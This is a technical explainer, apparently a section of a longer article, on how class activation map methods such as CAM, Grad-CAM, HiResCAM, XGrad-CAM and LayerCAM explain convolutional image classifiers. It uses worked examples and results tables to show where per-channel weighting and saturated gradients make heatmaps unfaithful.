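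The objection also does not apply when a developer starts with a suitable head, because the map then explains the same network that will make the decisions. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend choosing such a network, or at least one with a single fully connected layer, for which their method HiResCAM gives an exact map. The remaining question is how much this choice reduces accuracy.

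### Building the map into the network

Djoumessi and Berens (2025) tested this on medical images. Their method, SoftCAM, replaces the fully connected layers with 1 × 1 convolutions that output one map per class, then averages each map to get that class's score. The table gives disease detection accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Eye photographs | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 90.7 | 99.4 | 95.2 |
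| VGG-16 with SoftCAM | 91.5 | 99.4 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 | 99.4 | 95.3 |
| ResNet-50 with SoftCAM | 89.9 | 99.4 | 94.2 |

For ResNet-50, the change only swaps the order of the averaging and the linear layer, so the 1.1 points lost on chest X-rays must come from the training rather than the design. VGG-16 does test the effect of the design, and its differences are smaller than 1.1 points.

Djoumessi and Berens write that the conversion preserves VGG's parameter count, but this can't be true of the first fully connected layer in a standard VGG-16. A 1 × 1 filter covers only one cell of each map, so the replacement has 512 × 4,096, or about 2 million, weights instead of 103 million. If the conversion used such filters, the results suggest that most of the weights in VGG's head were unnecessary for these tasks.

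Once the map is part of the network, training can also shape it. Djoumessi and Berens added a penalty that pushes weak values in the map towards zero. With ResNet-50 on the eye photographs, the share of the 15 hottest patches that overlapped with damage marked by clinicians rose from 40% to 52%, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points. The maps' faithfulness score, measured by covering the hottest patches and tracking the network's confidence, barely changed (0.79 before and 0.78 after, where lower is better).

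#### FA-CNN

The network in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, a paper from March 2026, is called FA-CNN. It assigns channels to classes throughout the network. In an ordinary network, channel 12 of one layer has no particular connection to channel 12 of the next, because every convolution mixes the channels. FA-CNN limits the mixing. If $X_{L-1}$ is the output of the previous layer and $F$ stands for the convolutions in layer $L$, the new output is

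$$X_L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1} + \tfrac{1}{L}\tanh\big(F(X_{L-1})\big)\Big)$$

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the convolutions in layer 24, the last layer, can add or subtract at most 1/24. Each channel changes gradually and can keep its meaning from layer to layer.

The 100-class version of FA-CNN has 600 channels, six consecutive ones for each class. A class's six maps all have the same weight in its score, so averaging them gives the Grad-CAM map, up to a constant factor, and a single forward pass yields the maps for all classes. Neither the maps nor the weights can be negative, so FA-CNN can't show evidence against a class.

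The paper compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny images in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and on 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA-CNN | 93.1 | 77.0 | 81.8 |
| FA-CNN with an ordinary linear head | 93.8 | 75.3 | 77.5 |
| ResNet-18, same simple training | 93.6 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| Best ResNet, standard training | 94.9 | 78.1 | 83.4 |

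FA-CNN is between 1 and 2 points behind the best ResNet. The pooling head doesn't seem to be the cause, since it beats the linear head on two of the three datasets. FA-CNN's training was also simpler than the best ResNet's, with no momentum or weight decay, so better training might narrow the gap. Scale is a bigger concern, because at six maps per class, the full ImageNet would need 6,000 channels in every layer. A ResNet already qualifies for CAM, so FA-CNN's advantage over it is the class-ordered maps in its earlier layers.

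#### Top-GAP

Nieradzik and colleagues wanted to limit how much of the image a network can use. Their design enlarges the last three or four sets of feature maps to a common size, such as 56 × 56 cells, and adds them up. It then turns the result into one map per class. Each class score is the average of only the $k$ highest cells in that class's map. A penalty during training pushes the values in the map towards zero. They write that the restriction "fundamentally changes the way the network works internally".

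The map can highlight cells that don't contribute to the score, because Nieradzik and colleagues switch off the top-$k$ selection when drawing it and show every cell. Suppose a class map has the values 8, 6, 5 and 0, and $k$ is 2. The cell with the value 5 contributes nothing to the score of 7, yet it appears at more than half the maximum brightness. The penalty makes such cases less common but doesn't rule them out. Setting all cells outside the top $k$ to zero would fix this.

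Changing the network has little effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, VGG11 went from 70.4% to 69.9% and ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 69.7%. On smaller datasets, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.5. These figures somewhat overstate the changed networks' accuracy, because Nieradzik and colleagues tried several values of $k$ and reported only the best result.

### How much the constraint still matters

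CAM's architectural constraint rules out fewer designs for convolutional image classifiers now than it did when VGG and AlexNet were standard. Draelos and Carin had to remove the average pooling from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 for their experiments, because CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map on the standard versions.

CAM also works with newer networks. Yasuki and Taki (2024), in *CAM Back Again*, applied it to ConvNeXt and two other networks with unusually large filters. With one of these, RepLKNet, CAM drew acceptable boxes for 91.0% of the images in the standard set of bird photographs, compared with 73.2% in an earlier result using a ResNet. Yasuki and Taki attribute the improvement to feature maps that cover the whole bird instead of just its head.

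Accurate bounding boxes don't prove that the channel weights are right, however. Yasuki and Taki's ConvNeXt maps had a box accuracy of 67.3% when built only from channels with positive weights, and 66.6% when built only from channels with negative weights. Since box accuracy hardly distinguishes evidence for a class from evidence against it, it probably wouldn't reveal an error in handling ConvNeXt's layer normalization either.

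VGG, which remains common in comparisons of explanation methods, and MobileNetV3 still do not meet the constraint. Neither does a ResNet that has been fine-tuned with a hidden layer and a ReLU between the pooling and the classifier. If such a model is already in use, changing its architecture and retraining it would produce a different model, and the explanations would apply only to that new model. Explaining the original therefore requires channel weights from somewhere other than the classifier, and Grad-CAM takes them from the gradient.

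## How Grad-CAM replaces the classifier weight, and what averaging loses

In a GAP-linear head, the classifier weight $w_k^c$ is the rate at which the class score changes with the pooled value of channel $k$. VGG-16 has no such weight, but backpropagation still gives the derivative of its class score with respect to every cell of each feature map. Grad-CAM averages these derivatives over each map and uses the average as the channel weight.

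### The formula

Selvaraju and colleagues differentiate the class score before softmax. For each channel, the derivatives form a grid of the same size as the feature map, and the channel weight is the mean of that grid:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}$$

The heatmap is the usual weighted sum followed by a ReLU:

$$H_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k\Big)$$

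VGG-16 has 512 final feature maps of 14 × 14 cells, so the backward pass produces 100,352 derivatives, which averaging reduces to 512 channel weights. The same formula applies to a head with any number or kind of layers, as long as derivatives can pass through them.

### Why Grad-CAM equals CAM on a GAP-linear head

With a GAP-linear head, the score is $S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k + b_c$, where $F_k$ is the mean of channel $k$. Raising one cell of channel $k$ by a small amount $\delta$ raises $F_k$ by $\delta/Z$, and that raises the score by $w_k^c\,\delta/Z$. The derivative is therefore the same at every position:

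$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The mean of $Z$ equal numbers is that same number, so $\alpha_k^c = w_k^c/Z$ and

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A_k = \frac{1}{Z}M_c$$

The factor $1/Z$ is the same for every channel and cancels when the software scales the heatmap. The bias drops out because the derivative of a constant is zero. The only remaining difference is the ReLU, which the original CAM doesn't have.

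In the earlier example with class weights 2 and −1, each map has four cells, so every derivative is 0.5 in the first channel and −0.25 in the second. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map has 2 in the top left cell and −0.5 in the bottom right one, which are the two cells' exact contributions to the score of 1.5.

Most of this proof doesn't need the linear layer. If the score is any differentiable function $f(F_1, \dots, F_K)$ of the pooled values, the derivative at each cell is $\frac{1}{Z}\,\partial f/\partial F_k$, which is again the same for every cell, so averaging discards nothing. This applies to MobileNetV3, which has a hidden layer after the pooling. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, likewise finds that averaging the gradient is harmless at the layer just before global average pooling.

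Linearity makes the weights the same for every image and makes the map's cells add up to the class score. ConvNeXt is not linear after pooling because it applies layer normalization there. Averaging the gradient loses nothing in ConvNeXt either, but the gradient also passes through the normalization, so Grad-CAM's weights can differ from the adjusted classifier weights that CAM would use.

### What "partial linearization" means

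For any other head, Selvaraju and colleagues describe the channel weight as a "partial linearization" of the network after the feature maps. A linearization replaces a curved function with the linear function that has the same value and slope at the current point. Grad-CAM uses the slope of the head at the current image as if it were a set of classifier weights.

In VGG-16's head, this means multiplying the weight matrices of the three fully connected layers, leaving out every hidden unit whose ReLU is off. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, write the result as a sum over paths. Each path leads from a cell to the class score through hidden units that are all on, and contributes the product of the weights along it. The channel weight is the sum of these products divided by the number of cells.

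Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, prove what such a linearization leaves out if ReLU is the only nonlinear operation:

$$S_c = \sum_k\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}A_k(i,j) + \varepsilon$$

The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the later layers' biases, each multiplied by the derivative of the score with respect to its unit. In the earlier example with a hidden unit, the remainder is the constant −2, which is twice the size of the score.

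In practice the remainder seems to matter less than in this example. Fu and colleagues measured it on 1,000 images for AlexNet, two VGG networks, Inception-v3 and ResNet-101. On average it was small relative to the class score at the last convolutional layer but large at shallow layers.

The head has to be differentiable. ReLU and max pooling are differentiable except at isolated points, where the software assigns a derivative. A head that ends by picking the top category or looking up an answer in a table gives no usable gradient.

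Grad-CAM can also use outputs other than class scores. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about pictures, and asked the network what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

Avoiding retraining also preserves accuracy, but it makes the two methods harder to compare on ImageNet because the results come from different networks. In the table, the Grad-CAM results are for an unmodified VGG-16, and the CAM results are for the converted network of Zhou and colleagues.

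| Error on ImageNet (%) | Grad-CAM, original VGG-16 | CAM, converted VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Category and box, one guess | 56.5 | 57.2 |
| Wrong category, one guess | 30.4 | 33.4 |
| Category and box, five guesses | 46.4 | 45.1 |
| Wrong category, five guesses | 10.9 | 12.2 |

With one guess, Grad-CAM has a lower total error than CAM because its classifier is better. After subtracting classification error, Grad-CAM has 26.1 points of box error and CAM has 23.8. With five guesses, CAM's box error is also lower, by a similar margin. The two networks have different weights, so we can't use this comparison to determine how much of the gap in box error is due to averaging.

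The evidence for choosing the mean is weak. In tests by Selvaraju and colleagues, localization error was 59.65% with the mean of the gradients and 59.96% with the maximum. Absolute gradients gave a slightly lower error, 58.19%, even though they do not distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Removing the ReLU raised the error to 74.98%. The strongest argument for the mean is the proof above, which applies only to heads that start with global average pooling.

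### One weight per channel

Grad-CAM does not need global average pooling, but it keeps the single weight per channel that global average pooling had justified. If the head treats positions differently, a single weight cannot describe how it uses a feature map.

Take one feature map and a head that flattens it and applies one linear layer without a bias. The feature map and the position weights are

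$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2. Because the head is linear, the gradient at each cell is simply that cell's weight, and the mean of the four weights is −0.5. Grad-CAM therefore computes

$$-0.5A = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

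The heatmap is blank although the score is positive. Multiplying each cell by its own weight gives the actual contributions, which add up to 2:

$$W \odot A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\odot$ stands for multiplication cell by cell.

The two weights of −1 in the empty cells make the mean negative, though they don't affect the score because they multiply zeros. If both were +1, the score would still be 2, but the mean would be 0.5. The map would still not match the contributions. Grad-CAM would show 2 in the top left cell and 1 in the bottom right one, so a cell that lowers the score would appear at half the maximum brightness.

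A real network adds up hundreds of channels, so a completely blank map is probably rarer than one with heat in the wrong places.

The error can also make a map show the opposite of what it should. In a later version of their paper, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of the gradient to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident. In the example, the reversed map peaks in the top left cell, but setting that cell to zero lowers the score from 2 to −2.

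In VGG-16, for example, the gradient varies by position. Max pooling between the 14 × 14 feature maps and the fully connected layers keeps one cell from each 2 × 2 block. The other three have a derivative of zero, so at least 147 of the 196 derivatives in each channel are zero. Averaging removes the information about which cells the pooling kept, so Grad-CAM gives kept and discarded cells the same weight within each channel.

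### How large the error can get

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) bound this loss in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. They arrange the derivatives in a matrix $G$ with one row per position and one column per channel. Averaging replaces every entry in a column with the column's mean, which projects the column onto the uniform vector, whose entries are all equal.

Now let the feature maps change by a small amount $\Delta A$. The gradient predicts a change of $\langle G, \Delta A\rangle$ in the score, where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A method that uses other weights $V$ in place of $G$ predicts $\langle V, \Delta A\rangle$ instead, and the two predictions differ by at most

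$$\|G - V\|\,\|\Delta A\|$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, $G$ is (1, −1, −1, −1) and Grad-CAM uses −0.5 four times. The distance between them is √3, or about 1.73. Setting all the weights to zero would give a distance of 2, so by this measure the mean is only a little better than nothing.

Their alternative takes the spatial pattern from the gradient. A singular value decomposition splits $G$ into patterns of positions and channels, ordered by how much of the gradient each accounts for. Keeping only the leading pattern gives a bound no larger than Grad-CAM's, with equality only if the uniform vector is a leading pattern. Keeping all the patterns restores $G$, which gives HiResCAM.

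The abstract claims more than the proof shows. It says Grad-CAM's error is larger than that of "any rank-one estimate", meaning any weighting with a single spatial pattern for all channels. The proof compares Grad-CAM only with the best such weighting, and it compares upper limits on the errors, not the actual errors. For example, if all the cells of a channel change by the same amount, Grad-CAM predicts the change as accurately as the full gradient does.

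### HiResCAM

HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin proposed as a replacement for Grad-CAM, leaves out the averaging:

$$H_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k}\odot A_k\Big)$$

HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own derivative and then adds up the channels. It has no channel weight, so it doesn't fit the common formula of the CAM family.

For a head that flattens the feature maps and applies one linear layer, the derivative of the score with respect to $A_k(i,j)$ is the position weight $W_k^c(i,j)$. Before the ReLU, the map therefore shows exactly what each position adds to the score. The ReLU then keeps exactly the positions that raise the score. Since the derivatives are the classifier's weights, computing the map doesn't require a backward pass.

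The guarantee doesn't extend to deeper heads, and Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that offers one for every network. A head with a single input cell $a$ is enough to show why. Let the score be

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 3)$$

For $a = 4$, the score is 1 and the derivative is 1, so HiResCAM gives the cell a value of 4. The map correctly reflects the effect of a small change in the cell, but not the effect of removing it, since the score would still be 1 if the cell were zero.

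#### Measurements on photographs

Draelos and Carin tested Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object, using their versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without average pooling. They calculated the L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, between each heatmap and the locations the network had used. The distance is necessarily 0 for HiResCAM, because the reference is the same quantity that HiResCAM computes. For Grad-CAM, it ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the class and the network.

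They also asked people to compare the two heatmaps side by side for 250 image-class pairs. For each pair, five crowdsourcing workers judged which highlighted area was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the object. This produced 3,750 judgements from 42 workers, who didn't know which method had produced which map. Workers could also answer "about equal", so the percentages below don't add up to 100.

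| Class | Grad-CAM's distance, DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM's distance, ResNet-34 | Bigger: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM (%) | More focused: Grad-CAM / HiResCAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 2.80 | 3.03 | 63 / 14 | 60 / 14 |
| Dog | 1.47 | 2.57 | 71 / 14 | 53 / 26 |
| Person | 0.95 | 1.08 | 52 / 36 | 65 / 22 |
| Bus | 0.91 | 0.90 | 44 / 38 | 38 / 47 |
| Sofa | 0.71 | 0.63 | 67 / 27 | 80 / 13 |
| Potted plant | 0.70 | 0.64 | 22 / 68 | 40 / 45 |

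Workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, smoother in all 20, and more focused in 18. So people mostly thought the less faithful map fitted the object better, and Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped more with the object outlines overall. This is awkward for someone checking a classifier, because the map with the error in it looks more convincing.

The distances don't closely match what people saw. "Sofa" has the smallest distance on ResNet-34, yet workers called Grad-CAM's map bigger in two thirds of their judgements. I would therefore not conclude much from the difference between, say, 0.9 and 1.3.

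Draelos and Carin suspect that Grad-CAM enlarges the highlighted area by giving too much weight to a few strong feature maps. Their main support is a worked example in which those feature maps happened to cover more of the object.

In medical images, Grad-CAM's extra highlighting can cover the wrong organ. Draelos and Carin show two chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could conclude that the network relied on irrelevant anatomy and reject a sound model.

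*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which classifies software files by converting them into images, found so little difference between the two methods that it used only Grad-CAM for its measurements. Similar results are expected wherever the gradient hardly varies across positions.

#### A case for averaging

Cai gives a reason someone might still prefer the mean. Cai treats the positions in the feature maps as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the network's output. A player's Shapley value is the average increase in the payoff when that player joins, over all possible orders of joining. If we replace the head with its linearization, each position's Shapley value is its value in the HiResCAM map before the ReLU.

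Grad-CAM gives up this property but stays closer to the feature maps. Cai considers the feature maps more dependable than the gradients, which can be noisy or vanish. Averaging the gradients might then remove noise along with information. This is a reasonable defence of averaging for a deep head with erratic gradients, but it doesn't apply to a head with one linear layer, where the derivatives are exact weights and contain no noise.

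### XGrad-CAM and LayerCAM

XGrad-CAM keeps one weight per channel but chooses it differently. Fu and colleagues want the weights to satisfy two conditions as nearly as possible. Sensitivity requires the total heat from a channel to equal the drop in the score when that channel is set to zero. Conservation requires the heat from all channels together to equal the score. If one ignores the remainder $\varepsilon$ and the effect that removing one channel has on the contributions of the others, both conditions lead to

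$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}A_k(i,j)\,\dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}}{\sum_{i,j}A_k(i,j)}$$

This is again an average of the gradient, but it weights each cell by its activation, so cells with zero activation contribute nothing. In the example, the weight becomes (4 × 1 − 2 × 1)/6 = 1/3, and the map is no longer blank.

LayerCAM goes in the other direction and, like HiResCAM, gives every cell its own weight. It first sets negative derivatives to zero:

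$$H_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k}\Big)\odot A_k\Big)$$

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, designed it to locate objects more precisely, mainly by making maps from earlier layers usable.

The table applies all four methods to the same example, before the final ReLU. The score is 2.

| Method | Multiplier | Top left | Bottom right | Sum |
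|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | mean derivative, −0.5 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| XGrad-CAM | activation-weighted mean, 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | each cell's derivative | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| LayerCAM | each cell's derivative, if positive | 4 | 0 | 4 |

XGrad-CAM gets the total right but distributes it incorrectly, because the bottom right cell still looks like evidence for the class. LayerCAM highlights the correct cell in this example, but it can go wrong with several channels because it drops evidence against the class before adding the channels together. If one channel contributes 3 at some position and another contributes −5, LayerCAM shows 3, whereas HiResCAM adds them to get −2, which the final ReLU sets to zero.

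### A network that cannot use part of the image

The examples so far have been toy cases or comparisons that used HiResCAM as the reference. A stricter test requires a region known to have no effect on the output.

Game theorists call a player who never changes the outcome a dummy, and a fair division gives a dummy nothing. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) points out that Grad-CAM can break this rule if the gradient varies across positions. If the weights in the example were 1 in the top left cell and 0 everywhere else, their mean would be 0.25, and Grad-CAM would show 1 in the top left cell and 0.5 in the bottom right one, even though the bottom right cell has no effect on the head's output.

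Taimeskhanov and colleagues built whole networks with such dummy regions. They started with a theorem about an untrained one.

#### The theorem

The network in the theorem takes a greyscale image and has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, followed by a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are all zero, so the network can't use the lower half of the image, apart from a narrow strip at the border. All the other weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

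$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(i,j)\big] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\|m\|$$

Here $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling and $h' \times w'$ is their size after it. The last factor, $\|m\|$, is the length of the vector of pixel values in the image patch under the filter. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it also holds in the masked half.

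In the proof, each channel weight is an average of random classifier weights with mean zero, and it doesn't depend on the feature maps. For given feature maps, the weighted sum at any position is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the average after it is positive. The rest of the proof shows that enough filters respond to the patch to give this average a lower bound.

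The position affects the bound only through the patch. In this untrained network, Grad-CAM gives a patch in the masked half the same expected heat as an identical patch in the other half. Taimeskhanov and colleagues name the restriction to initialization as the main limit of their analysis, though they point to research in which networks stay close to their initial state during training under certain conditions.

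#### The trained network

To test whether the problem persists after training, they modified VGG-16. They removed the last max pooling layer and permanently set to zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the final feature maps to the first fully connected layer. The remaining five rows still depend on pixels well below them because the windows of successive convolutions overlap, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, have no influence on the output.

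After training on ImageNet, the masked network reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Top-1 accuracy was 66.5% with the mask and 71.5% without it. The loss is modest, probably because most ImageNet photographs have their subject in the middle.

The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images, one image for each of 100 kinds of animal, with a second animal of the same kind at the bottom:

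- STACK-MIX joins the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class.
- STACK-GEN consists of pictures from an image generator, which the researchers prompted for one animal stacked on another and cropped so that the lower animal was mostly in the dead zone.

The test is deliberately hard because the second animal activates the same feature maps as the first, but in a place that can't affect the prediction.

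The measure divides the L2 norm of the heatmap in the dead zone by the L2 norm of the whole heatmap. This differs from the dead zone's share of the total heat, which would be 24% for a uniform heatmap that scores about 49 on the table's scale. Lower scores are better, and the figures are averages.

| Method | Source of the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | each cell's derivative | 0.0 | 0.0 |
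| Score-CAM | output for masked images | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | drop in score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | mean derivative | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | activation-weighted mean derivative | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | weighted mean of positive derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | search for weights that maximize the score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | main pattern in the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |

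Every method with one weight per channel highlighted parts of the image that the network could not access. Eigen-CAM did worse than a map with equal heat everywhere would have. The results varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX, so the small differences among Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM don't establish a ranking. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau presented the same theorem and results at IJCAI 2025 in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*.

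If anything, the measure understates the heat in the masked rows. The head does not use nine of the 14 rows of cells, but the measure counts only heat in the bottom 54 pixel rows, which correspond to fewer than four rows of cells.

#### Why other channel weights don't help

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM compute their weights without derivatives, and they fail too. The toy example shows why better measurement of a channel's importance can't fix this. Ablation-CAM sets the feature map to zero, observes that the score falls from 2 to 0, and divides the drop by the original score. The weight is 1, which correctly reflects that the whole score depends on this channel. But multiplying the feature map by 1 gives

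$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the bottom right cell, which lowers the score, again looks like support for the class. Any positive weight would have this effect, and any weight of zero or less would leave the map blank. The failure comes from having one number per channel, wherever that number comes from.

HiResCAM's perfect result follows from how the researchers built the mask. Weights of zero make the derivatives zero in the bottom nine rows, so the product there is zero however active the cells are. The network has several fully connected layers, so the guarantee for heads with one linear layer doesn't apply. The test can't show whether HiResCAM divides the heat correctly among the five rows the network uses.

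HiResCAM can also mislead in the other direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no influence on the output. Pixels in the 37% in between can affect the score through overlapping convolution windows. The map correctly shows that the head ignores the cells there, but it is a mistake to infer that the pixels underneath have no influence.

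HiResCAM's map leaves out any cell where the derivative is zero. In the masked network, the derivative is zero because the head ignores the cell, but it can also be zero at a cell that the score depends on heavily.

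## Saturated gradients

A derivative can be zero at a cell that matters because of saturation, the state in which an input affects the output but a small change in it no longer does. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, even though reducing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

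Sundararajan and colleagues call the violated requirement sensitivity. If an input differs from a baseline in one feature and the network's outputs for the two differ, that feature must receive a non-zero share of the explanation. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image.

### Other reasons for a small gradient

"Vanishing gradients" usually refers to a problem in training. Backpropagation multiplies many factors to compute how the error depends on the weights of early layers, and if most of the factors are small, those layers learn slowly. Grad-CAM differentiates a class score with respect to feature maps in a trained network, so even one that trained without trouble can saturate on a particular image.

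An inactive ReLU, one with a negative input, also has a derivative of zero, but this doesn't always hide an input's effect. Suppose a score contains the term $\mathrm{ReLU}(F - 1)$ and the pooled value $F$ is 0.5. Lowering $F$ to zero would not change the term, so the zero derivative is accurate. In the network above, by contrast, the output is 1 because $x$ has switched the ReLU off, so the zero derivative hides the effect of $x$.

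Finally, a channel may have no effect on the output, for instance because every weight leading out of it is zero. Its derivative is then zero at every value, while a saturated channel's derivative is zero only on the flat part of the curve. The gradient at a single image is zero in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a larger change to the channel's value.

### The argument against Grad-CAM

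The usual case against gradients as channel weights appears in the Score-CAM paper by Wang and colleagues. They write that gradients in a deep network can be noisy and tend to vanish, because the sigmoid saturates and ReLU has a region with zero gradient. (The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1.) Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Networks contain functions with flat regions.
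2. A feature map that acts through a flat region can therefore matter to the class output while the gradient is close to zero.
3. Grad-CAM averages the gradient, so it gives this feature map too little weight.
4. The heatmap then leaves out part of what the network used.

Nearly all networks contain functions with flat regions, but only those in the head can saturate the gradients Grad-CAM uses. Backpropagation stops at the chosen feature maps, so a ReLU in an earlier layer has no effect on the derivative. Small weights alone don't distort the heatmap, because scaling cancels any factor that all the weights share. Saturation can therefore distort the heatmap only if a flat function in the head shrinks some weights more than others.

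Wang and colleagues support their case with one image and three feature maps, whose Grad-CAM weights are 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. They masked the image with each feature map in turn and recorded how much the class output rose. The map with the highest weight, which covered the animal's head, produced the smallest rise. They suggest that vanishing gradients and the pooling of gradients may explain this result.

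This mismatch can arise without saturation, because a Grad-CAM weight is an effect per unit of activation. In a linear head, a channel with weight 2 and pooled value 1 adds 2 to the score, while one with weight 1 and pooled value 5 adds 5. Masking the image also changes all the other feature maps, so the test doesn't isolate one channel.

The argument is still common. Eshghi and colleagues list gradient saturation as a recurring gap in the group of explanation methods for convolutional networks that includes Grad-CAM.

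### Two channels under one ceiling

Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be two pooled channels, and let the output be their sum with a ceiling of 1:

$$y = \min(F_1 + F_2,\ 1) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - F_1 - F_2)$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use a network of this kind in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, which introduced DeepLIFT. They point out that both gradients and methods that remove one input at a time fail on it.

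The table compares four ways to measure each channel's importance. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The baseline here is (0, 0).

| Measure | $F_1$ at (1, 1) | $F_2$ at (1, 1) | $F_1$ at (2, 0) | $F_2$ at (2, 0) |
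|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop in output when removed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output when kept alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradient | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a network outputs min(1, a + b), where a and b are the activations of two channels. At (1, 1), both gradients are zero, so the Grad-CAM heatmap is blank. Removing one channel doesn't reveal its importance either, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. Keeping only one channel shows that each can produce the full output, but the two scores then add up to 2, twice the actual output. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient with respect to each channel is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each. In general, the values assigned by integrated gradients add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

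At (2, 0), only the first channel contributes to the output. Removing it lowers the output from 1 to 0, yet the gradient is still zero. Redundancy between channels can mislead a removal test, but the gradient fails to reflect the first channel's contribution even without redundancy.

A blank map at least warns the viewer that something is wrong. A third channel can hide the problem:

$$y = \min(F_1 + F_2,\ 1) + 0.1\,F_3$$

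If all three channels equal 1, the output is 1.1 and the gradients are 0, 0 and 0.1. Grad-CAM then shows only the third channel, and scaling raises it to full brightness even though it contributes only 0.1 to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues report a similar effect in a photograph of a fireboat, where the pixel gradients highlighted irrelevant features.

### Heads in which the class score cannot saturate

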